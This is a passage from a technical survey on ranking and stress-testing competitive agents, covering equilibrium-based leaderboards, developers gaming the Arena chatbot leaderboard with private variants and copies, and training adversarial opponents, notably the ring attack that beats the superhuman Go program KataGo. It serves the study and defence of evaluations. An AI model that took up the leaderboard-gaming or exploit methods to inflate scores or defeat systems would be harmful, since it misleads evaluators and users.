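Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery to deal with this. The evaluator keeps the groups of voters separate and chooses the lottery's probabilities so that the worst-served group does as well as possible. The drawback is that the evaluator has to decide in advance which groups matter.

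A maximal lottery picks winners but doesn't rank the rest. Lanctot and colleagues get a full ranking by removing the winners and solving the game again for the remaining agents, much as Nash clustering does. On AgentBench, each of the first six rounds had a single winner, starting with GPT-4. In the seventh round, two models shared the probability, 56% to 43%. This version treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents, so it doesn't need to compare scores between tasks. Nash averaging does need to compare them, and on raw Atari scores it would put all its weight on a skiing game because that game's scores are below −10,000.

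### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging and maximal lotteries both require a two-player, zero-sum game. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu et al., 2025) extends the idea to any number of players and any payoffs.

They use a looser kind of equilibrium, the coarse correlated equilibrium. A referee announces a probability for each combination of the players' strategies and will draw one combination at random. Before the draw, each player either agrees to play their part in whatever is drawn or chooses one fixed strategy to use instead. A strategy's deviation gain is what a player would gain, on average, by opting out and always using that strategy. The announced probabilities are an equilibrium if every strategy's deviation gain is zero or negative.

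A game can have many such equilibria. The algorithm looks for one that minimizes the largest deviation gain. It records that number as the rating of every strategy whose gain can't go lower, then repeats the search for the remaining strategies. Different equilibria may produce the same gains, but the gains are unique, so the ratings are too.

For example, suppose two sellers each choose the east or the west market, and each earns 1 if they choose different markets and 0 if they choose the same one. The referee draws "east, west" or "west, east" with equal probability, and sellers who follow the draw always earn 1. A seller who always goes east instead finds the other one there half the time and earns 0.5 on average, a deviation gain of −0.5. By symmetry the gain is the same for west, so both strategies are rated −0.5. If a copy of the east strategy is added for each seller, a plain average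 over the opponent's three options gives east 1/3 and west 2/3, so west looks better. The deviation ratings of all three strategies are still −0.5.

Marris and colleagues proved that deviation ratings always exist, don't change when a strategy is copied, and never rank a strategy below one that it matches or beats in every situation. In two-player zero-sum games, they equal the Nash averages, apart from a constant. The algorithm solves at most one linear program per strategy. Collecting the data takes the most work, because the evaluator needs a result for every combination of strategies.

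### What the methods do to language-model rankings

A vote on a chatbot leaderboard depends on the question as well as on the two models, so users can copy questions as well as models. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judge every pair of answers from 17 language models to 500 questions. They then set up a game with three players. One player picks a question, and the other two, the "king" and the "rebel", each pick a model and try to win on that question. The first player earns more when the question separates the two models clearly, and the rebel receives a penalty for picking the same model as the king.

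Without copied questions, the equilibrium and Elo rankings were nearly the same, with a few models differing by one or two places. Liu and colleagues then added copies of questions on which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the top model, did badly. After 250 copies it had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it was still first in the equilibrium ranking after 500. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, and they warn that a judge may favour its own answers. The test is therefore poor evidence about which model is best, though it is good evidence that copies don't affect the equilibrium ranking.

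Liu and colleagues also simulated developers who kept releasing models that would top the ranking. With Elo, the models specialised in whichever skill the starting questions tested most, while with equilibrium ratings, successive models improved on different skills.

A leaderboard meant to reflect what users want should count every question, including copies. If 80% of users ask about coding, coding should get 80% of the weight. Lanctot and colleagues therefore chose methods that ignore copied agents but count every task. Liu and colleagues answer that this protects an open leaderboard against copied agents but not against copied questions, since anyone can submit the same question many times. The right choice depends on whether the evaluator trusts the questions to represent real use.

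Methods based on equilibria also tend to produce ties. When Marris and colleagues applied one to data from LiveBench, which tests models on 18 tasks, four models tied for first: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each was especially good at a different task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, excelled at writing code and Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising. Elo separated the four, but their order depended on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark happened to include.

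On votes from Arena, the ordinary maximal lottery in the study by Khalaf and colleagues gave all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which beat every other model overall but did much less well among users who asked questions in certain languages. The robust lottery mixed Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4, and its win rate in its worst language group was substantially higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's in its own worst group. The mixture is more useful to a company that can offer several models than to someone who has to pick one for everybody.

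### Private variants on Arena

A ranking method that ignores clones in the pool doesn't help if a developer tests the clones in private and enters only the one with the luckiest score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some companies were doing something close to this on Arena, where they could see the scores of all their variants and publish only the best. Before Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it had 27 unnamed variants in Arena's battles and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten unnamed variants.

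To measure the benefit, the researchers entered two identical copies of their own model, Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The researchers also ran a simulation, but the paper gives conflicting results, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

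LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes these findings. It argues that the two identical copies did not really differ, because their confidence intervals overlap, and that the simulation's result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It also says that the rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, argues that choosing the best variant is what a benchmark is for if the variants really differ in quality, and that only the luck in the scores is a bias. LMArena's own simulation put this bias at about 11 points for the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each.

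LMArena is probably right about the size of the effect, but 11 points is not small on this leaderboard. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-ranked model won only 58% of its votes against the twentieth. That is a gap of 56 points over 19 places, or about three points per place, so an 11-point bonus is worth nearly four places. The random error in a score shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so the bonus would be about 19 points with 1,000 votes per variant, the minimum for a listing.

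Choosing the best variant is also harder to defend if the public gets a different one. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised to please human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and added the publicly available version to the leaderboard. Private variants also bring in more of the users' questions, which developers can train on. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports collecting 5.9% of the questions with one variant and 19.4% with three.

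Fresh votes are the simplest remedy, because votes cast after the release don't depend on which variant the developer picked. If a model has an 11-point bonus from 3,000 early votes, another 3,000 votes cut it to about 5.5 points, and discarding the early votes removes it. LMArena first promised to mark scores as provisional when a company had tested more than ten variants at once. Under the later rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the score of any model that Arena tested anonymously before release stays preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. For models that Arena lists before their public release, the company must also confirm in writing that the public model will be identical. Companies can still test several variants and withdraw them, and Arena shares those results only with the company. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended limiting the number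 of variants and publishing every score.

Collecting fresh votes doesn't stop developers from gaining by openly releasing copies of their models. Hays and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry leaderboard rewards these copies even if the Bradley–Terry model describes voters perfectly. Suppose ten companies each enter one equally good model, so each company has a 10% chance of coming first. If one company enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%, because chance affects each copy's rating separately. They also simulated Arena's leaderboards as they stood on 1 January 2026. Some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy, and the gains were largest on leaderboards with few votes per pair, such as the one for coding. Maximal lotteries and Nash averaging don't prevent this either, because they identify copies by their results, which differ by chance.

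As a remedy, Hays and colleagues propose making each company rank its own models in advance. No model can then score higher than a model its company ranked above it. For example, two copies of Aya Vision 8B scored 1069 and 1052. If the company had ranked the lower-scoring copy first, both would get 1052. Otherwise, their scores would not change. Since the company can't know which copy will be luckier, its top copy does no better on average than a single entry would. However, the rule can discourage honest rankings. If a company has a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one, an unlucky score for the closed model can also lower the score of the open one, which might otherwise have led the open models. The company may then prefer to rank the open model first.

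### Choosing a method

| Question | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| What will the agent score against a known field? | Average score, weighted by how many real players use each strategy | The field may change |
| Who will win the next game? | Elo or Bradley–Terry, with one entry per distinct agent | Poor predictions for lopsided pairings |
| Which agent is safest if opponents can choose their strategy? | Nash averaging | Large jumps when a close result flips |
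| Which model or mixture of models should a service offer? | Maximal lottery, or the robust version if the mix of users may change | No full ranking, and often ties |
| Where will players end up if they keep switching to whatever beats the current strategy? | α-Rank | Copies change the answer |
| How good is a strategy when there are several sides, or when both sides can gain? | Deviation ratings | Needs a result for every combination |

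Whichever method an evaluator uses, they can check the ranking in two ways without running new games. They can duplicate each agent in turn and recompute the ranking, which shows how far a developer could move it by entering copies. They can also remove each agent in turn, which would have exposed the instability that Lanctot and colleagues found in the Atari results. If first place changes in either check, the evaluator should report a tie or publish the payoff matrix instead of naming a winner.

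## Building an opponent to find weaknesses

Duplicating or removing agents shows how much a ranking depends on the existing pool, but not how an agent would do against an opponent that nobody has entered yet. Rivals may build such an opponent, especially if they can study the agent first, so an evaluator should try to build one before they do.

### Exploitability

The usual measure of an agent's worst case is its exploitability:

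exploitability of A = v − (A's score against the best response to A)

Here v is the value of the game, the score an equilibrium player gets against a perfect opponent. If the rules are the same for both sides, v is 50%. In poker the two seats have different values, and nobody knows them for the larger versions of the game. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, avoid needing these values by finding the best response for each seat and averaging the two results, which cancels the seat values out.

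In the four-strategy example, the calculation takes one line per strategy:

| Strategy | Best response | Score against it | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | P | 10% | 40 points |
| Half R, half G | P | 32.5% | 17.5 points |
| Equal mix of R, P and S | G | 45% | 5 points |
| G | G | 50% | 0 |

R ties against the equal mix, but its exploitability is eight times as large. *GENSTRAT* found that the best language models broke even against equilibrium play in small card games. An equilibrium strategy avoids losing but often does little to punish mistakes, so those models could still be exploitable, as R is.

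Exploitability depends only on the agent and the rules of the game, so it doesn't change when the opponents do. It also doesn't predict how an agent will score against a particular set of opponents. For example, R outscores G when most opponents play S.

Evaluators usually have to estimate exploitability by searching for a strong opponent. The search may miss the best one, so the estimate is a lower bound. Suppose an evaluator tests R against only R, S and G. G does best and holds R to 45%, so the evaluator reports an exploitability of 5 points. The true figure is 40, which the evaluator would have found by trying P.

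### Exact answers in limit poker

In a small enough game, a computer can find the best response to an agent exactly. Once the agent's strategy is fixed, its moves can be treated as chance events with known probabilities. The computer works backwards from the ends of the game. At each of its own decisions, it picks the move with the highest average payoff, given how likely the agent is to hold each possible hand.

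Limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet, has 9.17 × 10^17 game states. Visiting each state once would take about ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson and colleagues avoided most of this work by organising the calculation around what both players can see. A player can hold up to 1,326 different two-card hands, and the odds on the agent's cards barely depend on which hand the opponent holds. The program can therefore look up the agent's strategy once for all of the opponent's possible hands instead of once for each. They estimate that this made the program about 110 times faster, and they added other shortcuts, such as treating equivalent suits as the same.

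They then measured the worst case of more than three dozen strategies, using ten years of processor time in total. Most poker programs simplify the game by grouping similar hands together, and programs with finer groups were less exploitable. But a better worst case did not always bring better tournament results. *DeepStack* (2017), which describes a program for no-limit hold'em, says the two have no visible relationship in limit hold'em.

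### Local best response

No-limit hold'em lets players choose the size of their bets, which raises the number of decision points to more than 10^160 and rules out an exact calculation. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, proposed a cheap substitute called local best response. It plays ordinary hands against the target as follows:

1. It keeps a list of every hand that the target could hold, all equally likely at first.
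2. After each action by the target, it asks how often the target would take that action with each hand, and updates the probabilities.
3. On its own turn, it estimates the value of calling and of several bet sizes, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards. It takes the best option, or folds if none is worth more than zero.

The method plays by the normal rules, so its average winnings can't exceed those of the true best response.

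Lisý and Bowling applied local best response to four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed entries of 2016. Each match between that year's top three had been decided by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Against local best response, every program lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, while a player who folded every hand would lose 0.75. The programs also ranked differently by exploitability than by match results, since second-placed Slumbot had beaten third-placed Act1 but was easier to exploit.

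The size of the estimate depends heavily on how the evaluator sets up the search. Lisý and Bowling checked this on a player who always calls, whose exploitability is easy to work out by hand:

| Options for local best response | Winnings per hand, in big blinds |
|---|---|
| Fold or call only | 0 |
| Fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything, in all four rounds | 34 |
| The same options, but only in the last two rounds | 49 |
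| True best response | 50 |

The method does worse when it bets in every round because it is greedy. It bets everything as soon as it is a slight favourite, even though waiting for more cards would show which hands are worth the money.

The search can also miss a weakness completely. One program in the study knew its own cards exactly but considered only a few bet sizes. When local best response used the same few sizes, it lost 0.54 big blinds per hand and so found no weakness, although a true best response with those sizes wins 0.09. When local best response could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2.4 big blinds per hand.

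### Training the opponent

Local best response relies on knowledge of poker. A more general method is to freeze the target and train a second program to beat it. This makes the game a single-player problem for the second program, so standard reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from game results) can train it. *OpenHoldem* (2020) offers this method for no-limit poker alongside local best response. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) combines reinforcement learning with a search that looks ahead using the target's own strategy.

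In two games small enough to solve exactly, the trained opponent found 86% to 93% of the true exploitability (Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker) and 94% to 97% (Liar's Dice). In no-limit hold'em with four betting options, it found 99% of the exploitability of a player who acts at random, while local best response found only 65%. Against a player who always calls, the trained opponent found 69% and local best response 99%, because local best response is calculated as if the rest of the hand were only calls. An evaluator with the resources to run both should do so and keep the larger figure.

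The general method takes a lot of compute. In Leduc poker, computing the exact answer takes 30 microseconds, while training an opponent takes 150 seconds, 5 million times as long. For chess and Go, Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day.

Training an opponent can also fail for reasons unrelated to the target's strength. In chess, the trained opponent beat an early version of the target but none of the later ones. Those later versions were still beatable, since the final network without lookahead played at roughly the lowest level of Stockfish. Timbers and colleagues think the opponent never won a game at the start of training, so it had no successes to learn from.

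In games without luck or hidden information, exploitability is a poor way to tell strong agents from weak ones. A chess program that always plays the same way gets the worst possible score if a single line beats it, so a strong program with one such flaw is as exploitable as one that resigns on move one. Timbers and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much training it takes to find an exploit.

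### Self-play, fictitious play and response oracles

Developers also use best responses to make agents stronger. The simplest method, self-play, trains an agent against its latest version, and it can cycle. Starting from R, the best reply is P, then S, then R again, and the agent never discovers G. Fictitious self-play trains each new version against an even mixture of all the earlier ones. In two-player zero-sum games, an idealised form of it approaches an equilibrium. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) choose the mixture by solving the game among the versions found so far. *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula. In the example, PSRO starts with R and learns P. P alone is the equilibrium of those two, so the next version is S. The equilibrium of R, P and S is an even mix, and the best reply to that is G. Nothing beats G, so the method stops. In a large game, PSRO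 has to train each reply, so it may also stop because training missed a better one.

Li and colleagues used PSRO to train a program for Xiangqi (Chinese chess), then trained opponents to beat it. The best opponent they found won 8.41% of its games against the PSRO program and 25.53% against a program trained by self-play. These figures suggest that the PSRO program was harder to beat, but they are weaker evidence that either program was close to perfect, because the search for opponents was approximate and the figures count only wins.

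### AlphaStar's league

The largest published test of these ideas is AlphaStar, which Google's AI company DeepMind built to play StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) describes how it trained in a league, a population of agents that play one another. Each agent began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, then improved through reinforcement learning for 44 days. From time to time, the system saved a frozen copy of each agent, and by the end the league held almost 900 of these copies.

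Twelve agents trained at once, spread over the game's three playable races:

| Type | Number | Opponents | Weakness it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen players, 15% old rivals that have started beating them again and past main exploiters | Forgetting how to beat old strategies |
| Main exploiters | 3 | The current main agents, or earlier versions of them if these are too strong | Flaws specific to the current main agents |
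| League exploiters | 6 | All frozen players | Flaws that the whole league shares |

An exploiter only has to find a strategy that works, even if it is not a good all-round player. The main agents then play against frozen copies of it and have to learn a defence. The system resets main exploiters to their human-imitating starting point every time it saves a copy of them, and league exploiters a quarter of the time. The resets keep exploiters looking for new weaknesses instead of refining an old trick.

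Playing all the frozen players equally often would waste games on opponents that the agent already beats. AlphaStar therefore weights each frozen opponent by (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against it and a higher p shifts more games to the hardest opponents. For example, an agent that plays R wins 50%, 10% and 90% of its games against frozen copies of R, P and S. With p = 1, the weights are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, so the agent plays 33% of its games against R, 60% against P and 7% against S. An even mixture would give P only a third of the games, and the agent might keep losing to it. Agents that lose too much use the weight x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents near their own level.

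Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league by leaving some out, in a smaller set-up with one map and one race. The first tests compared ways of choosing opponents for the main agents:

| Opponents in training | Rating against test opponents | Lowest win rate against own past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1143 | 69% |
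| Past versions, weighted by difficulty | 1273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half weighted past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Self-play alone reached almost the same rating as the mixture, so ratings alone would have given an evaluator little reason to keep the past versions. But at least one earlier version of the self-play agent beat it more than half the time, as happens when an agent cycles through strategies.

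Adding main exploiters to the mixture raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. The paper's rating formula uses the number e where the chess formula uses 10, so a lead of 284 points means winning about 67% of games, compared with 84% under the chess formula. Relative population performance, which compares whole populations and is explained in the next section, rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. The test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, which probably favours agents that trained against similar opponents.

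Training on human games mattered even more than exploiters. An agent trained without human games was rated 149, while one of the game's easiest built-in bots was rated 418. A league can expose only the weaknesses its members can find, and an agent exploring at random almost never discovers a complete StarCraft strategy.

### The league as a measuring instrument

The frozen players also form a large payoff matrix, which DeepMind filled in with about 130 million games. It used the matrix to check whether training was making progress or going round in circles. At each date, the equilibrium of all the players so far put most of its weight on recent ones, so old strategies had mostly stopped being useful. Among Protoss players, the researchers counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, and about 200 among main agents only. (They counted a cycle only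 if each of its three players beat the next at least 70% of the time.)

The success rate of AlphaStar's main exploiters fell during training, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. It may also mean that the exploiters were falling behind. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a later StarCraft league with one main agent and eight exploiters, makes this criticism and concludes that AlphaStar could have used the exploiters' computing power better. In the later league, exploiters kept training instead of starting over, and they stayed competitive with the main agent throughout. An exploiter's failure is therefore evidence of the agent's robustness only if the exploiter had a fair chance of success.

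A second check avoided this problem. The researchers trained 17 opponents to follow particular human strategies, such as an early rush, and kept them out of the league. The main agents could beat a steadily growing share of these strategies.

AlphaStar then played people on Battle.net, the game's official online ladder, under anonymous accounts. The version that only imitated humans rated above 84% of players, the version after 27 days of league training was in the top 0.5%, and the final version was above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players. Both the ladder and the league showed that the agent had improved a great deal, but they measured different things. Ladder opponents didn't know they were facing AlphaStar and couldn't practise against it, and Vinyals and colleagues say that the ratings do not directly measure how it would hold up under repeated play. They stopped the mid-training test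 early because players had begun to see through the anonymity.

Leagues also take a lot of computing. Nine of AlphaStar's twelve training agents were exploiters, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the extra computing as the method's main drawback. Later work, such as *Minimax Exploiter* (2023), tries to train exploiters with less data. An evaluator who only wants to test one finished agent needs far less computing, because training one exploiter at a time against a frozen copy of that agent is enough.

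### Beating a superhuman Go program

The best-known test of this kind targeted KataGo, the strongest Go program that the public can download. KataGo plays at about the level of top professionals without looking ahead, and far better than any human with lookahead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing that had gone into training KataGo itself. These programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though they lost to amateurs.

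This is a cycle in which the trained program beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the trained program. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that cycles become rarer as skill increases. That may be true among strong players, but a strong player can still lose to a weak one that specialises in beating it. None of the ranking methods, including Nash averaging, would have revealed this weakness, because the specialist didn't exist until someone trained it.

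The training resembled KataGo's own, with two changes. The new program learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. To give the new program a chance of winning early, the researchers started it against old, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved. The chess opponent of Timbers and colleagues lacked this kind of help.

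The first exploit took only 0.13% of KataGo's training budget. It tricked KataGo into ending the game early, under a computer scoring rule that human players would find strange, and it worked only when KataGo used little or no lookahead. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar scoring trick against their own Go program. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick, trained again, and found that KataGo misjudges large groups of its own stones that form a ring and lets the opponent capture them. The new program won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The original KataGo lost 72% of games even when it examined ten million. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help, and the method also worked on other superhuman Go programs.

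### The attempts to repair it

Go looks like an easy place to fix such a flaw, because the weakness is easy to describe and a novice can learn the defence. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three repairs:

- KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the attack.
- Tseng and colleagues trained a copy of KataGo against a succession of attackers for nine rounds, training a new attacker each time.
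- They built a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's network design was to blame.

The first two repairs worked against the attacks that they had been trained on. KataGo's official version never lost to the original attacker, and after nine rounds the second program beat all the earlier attackers. The vision transformer learned only from games against itself, and it lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker. Then the researchers trained new attackers:

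| Target | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, stronger attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 network is the newest in the study. Its developer had already added positions from two earlier attackers to its training, but the new attacker still won with another version of the ring. The December 2023 network also lost to a quite different trick, which leads the network to give away two stones for nothing.

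The repairs made the attacks harder. The original attacker beat unrepaired KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 positions per move, while one new attacker won only 4% at that setting after the nine rounds. But attackers still needed much less computing than their targets, under 5% as much in one case and 26% in another. Tseng and colleagues conclude that developers can defend a program against any one fixed attack with little computing, but not against all attacks. The failure of the vision transformer suggests that the cause lies in self-play training or in neural networks generally. The researchers suggest population methods such as PSRO as one possible remedy, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never see the positions that expose its mistakes.

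### Budget, access and a report of no exploit

Before searching for weaknesses, an evaluator has to decide how much computing to use. That depends on who might attack the agent, but one round figure is rarely enough. Tseng and colleagues plot the attacker's win rate against the computing it has used, so readers can see whether the curve was still rising when the search stopped. Against the program from the nine rounds, an attacker needed 500 days of processing on one graphics chip to win 60% of games when the target examined 256 positions per move. When the target examined 4,096 positions, the attacker was winning only 4% of games after about 1,400 days, when its training had levelled off. Evaluators should also report the target's settings, since the same agent can look very weak or nearly safe depending on how many positions it examines.

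Several different searches are better than one long one. The attacker that found the stone-giving trick started from an early, half-trained version of the original attacker, so it could explore more freely. Attackers that started from the finished version mostly found new forms of the ring.

Access to the target matters as much as budget. Computing a local best response requires knowing how the target would play every hand it could hold. The Go researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, though they couldn't see its internal weights. Someone who can only play games against a hosted program has a much harder search, so their failure to find an exploit is weak evidence that an opponent with a stolen copy would also fail. The evaluator should have at least as much access as the best-informed rival is likely to get. The target also has to stay frozen during the search, or the attacker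 will be looking for weaknesses in an agent that keeps changing.

If the search finds a winning opponent, the evaluator should check that it is exploiting a weakness and isn't simply a better player. Wang and colleagues did this by looking for a third player who loses to the target but beats the attacker. When the target is KataGo, amateurs do both. The evaluator should also look at how the attacker wins, because a win that relies on an oddity in the scoring software may not matter where the agent will be used. In that case the evaluator can block the trick and search again, as Wang and colleagues did.

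A failure to find an exploit is the hardest result to report well, because either a strong agent or a weak search could produce it. The most useful safeguard is to run the same search on a target with a known flaw, such as the always-calling poker player or the original KataGo. If the search misses the known flaw, its failure against the new agent isn't evidence that the agent is strong. Playing more games doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise win rate for the same attacker. If an attacker loses all of 300 games, its true win rate is probably below 1%, but another attacker's could be higher.

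A good report might read: "We ran four searches from different starting points, each with 10% of the agent's training budget and the ability to query its network. The best opponent scored 38% against the agent at 4,096 positions per move, and its score had stopped rising. The same search beat last year's version in 94% of games." A copy of the agent would score 50%, so the search found no evidence that the agent is exploitable. These details also let a reader who knows a better attack see that the evaluators haven't tried it.

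## Separating an agent's progress from its opponents' progress

Evaluators often want to know how much better this year's agent is than last year's. Suppose an agent scored 50% last year and its successor scores 50% this year. Either nothing improved, or the agent and its opponents improved together. An evaluator who saved last year's agent and last year's pool can find out by playing the two missing combinations:

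| | Old pool | New pool |
|---|---|---|
| **Old agent** | 50% | 25% |
| **New agent** | 80% | 50% |

The agent part of a score change is the effect of replacing the agent while the pool stays the same, and the pool part is the effect of replacing the pool while the agent stays the same. If the evaluator replaces the agent first, the score goes from 50% to 80% and then back to 50%, so the agent part is +30 points and the pool part is −30. If the evaluator replaces the pool first, the score goes from 50% to 25% and then back to 50%, so the pool part is −25 and the agent part is +25. In both orders, the parts add up to the total change of zero.

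The evaluator should report both orders. The +30 measures the agent's improvement against last year's opponents, and the +25 measures what the owner gained by upgrading, since the old agent would score only 25% against this year's opponents.

The two figures can have opposite signs. In the four-strategy example, suppose a developer replaces R with S in the year when the field moves from mostly S to mostly P. R scored 78% against the old pool and S scores 78% against the new one, so the score doesn't change. But the agent part is −28 points measured against the old pool, where S scores only 50%, and +56 measured against the new pool, where R scores only 22%. The average, +14, doesn't show that the switch hurts against the old pool and helps against the new one.

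Some disagreement between the two orders comes from the percentage scale. A gain of 100 Elo points raises a 50% score to 64% but a 90% score only to 94%. It therefore helps to convert the scores to Elo points, treating each pool as a single opponent. In the first example, this makes the agent part 241 Elo points against the old pool and 191 against the new one, so the gain is still smaller against the new pool. The two orders can also disagree by chance. With 400 games per combination and no draws, the gap between +30 and +25 has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so it could easily be luck.

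Separating an agent's progress from its opponents' progress requires an old version of the agent and an old pool of opponents that both still run. The method doesn't work for fund managers, because nobody can replay an old market.

Developers can also separate an agent's progress from its opponents' progress while they improve the agent. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) describes OASE, a method for language-model agents that revise their own library of skills. An editing program proposes several revisions, and OASE tests each revision and the current version against the same sample of saved past opponents. Because the opponents are the same, any difference in results comes from the revision or from luck. This measures the agent's progress only against past opponents, so a revision that passes could still do worse against future ones.

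### Local, historical and global progress

Researchers studying competitive coevolution faced this problem in the 1990s. In their experiments, two populations of programs, such as simulated predators and prey, evolved against each other. In each generation, the algorithm kept the programs that did best against the other population and made slightly altered copies of them.

Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, use three terms that go back to the computer scientist Thomas Miconi:

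- Local progress is improvement against current opponents.
- Historical progress is improvement against opponents from earlier generations.
- Global progress is improvement against all possible opponents, including ones the agent has never met.

Nobody can play all possible opponents, so researchers can only estimate global progress.

### The table of ancestors

In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a way to check for historical progress, called "Current Individual versus Ancestral Opponents". The researcher saves the best program, or champion, of every generation and later plays each champion against the opposing champions of the same and all earlier generations. The results go into a triangular table, usually drawn in shades of grey.

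Suppose one agent trains against its latest version and goes round the cycle from R to P to S. The table below gives each generation's score against its ancestors:

| | Gen. 1 (R) | Gen. 2 (P) | Gen. 3 (S) | Gen. 4 (R) | Gen. 5 (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gen. 2 (P)** | 90% | | | | |
| **Gen. 3 (S)** | 10% | 90% | | | |
| **Gen. 4 (R)** | 50% | 10% | 90% | | |
| **Gen. 5 (P)** | 90% | 50% | 10% | 90% | |
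| **Gen. 6 (S)** | 10% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 90% |

Each generation beats the previous one 90% of the time, but generation 4 is the same strategy as generation 1, so there has been no overall progress. The cycle appears as diagonal bands of equal scores. With steady progress, the scores in each row would rise towards the left, because older opponents would be easier to beat.

The table can reveal a cycle only if it covers enough generations. After two generations, it shows only that P beats R, which looks like ordinary progress. Balduzzi and colleagues point out more generally that an agent that seems worse than another may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has seen yet.

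Bands this neat rarely appear in practice. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) evolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players, each with its own probabilities of choosing the three moves. A full cycle took about 40 generations, and the bands were clear after smoothing. But irregular cycles produced a patchwork of rectangles that they call tartan. Each rectangle is a period in which neither side changed its strategy.

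Cartlidge and Bullock showed that populations drifting at random also produce tartan patterns, which some researchers had taken as evidence of cycles. Of 22 plots they found in the literature, ten were tartan, eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and none had regular bands. They recommend a further check that suits the game, such as recording the generations in which the champion mostly plays Paper and looking for a repeating sequence.

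### Master and dominance tournaments

In the master tournament, which Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano introduced in 1998, each champion plays opponents from every generation, including later ones. If an agent beats future opponents more often than its ancestors did, it has improved against opponents it never trained on, which is some evidence of global progress.

In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon studied two populations of simulated creatures that fight for control of a cube. Each population had 500 generations, so testing every generation of one against every generation of the other would take 250,000 matches. They used only every tenth generation, which cut the number to 2,500, and argue that this loses only short-term detail.

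One of their squares shows how a population can discard a good strategy. At about generation 110, population 2 had a champion that could beat every sampled champion from population 1's entire run. The algorithm replaced it with a creature that did slightly better against the current rival. Population 1 then found a counter to the replacement and took the lead, although the discarded champion would have beaten the new leaders. In the split, the replacement had a positive agent part against the current opponent and a negative one against later opponents.

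*Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2004) uses a method that takes less computation, called the dominance tournament. The champion of the first generation is the first dominant strategy. Each later champion becomes dominant only if it beats every earlier dominant strategy.

In the R, P and S lineage, R is the first dominant strategy and P is the second. S beats P but loses to R, so it doesn't qualify, and neither do later copies of R, P or S. If G appeared in generation 7, it would beat both R and P and become the third. The list would therefore leave out the repeated cycling and include G, the one real advance.

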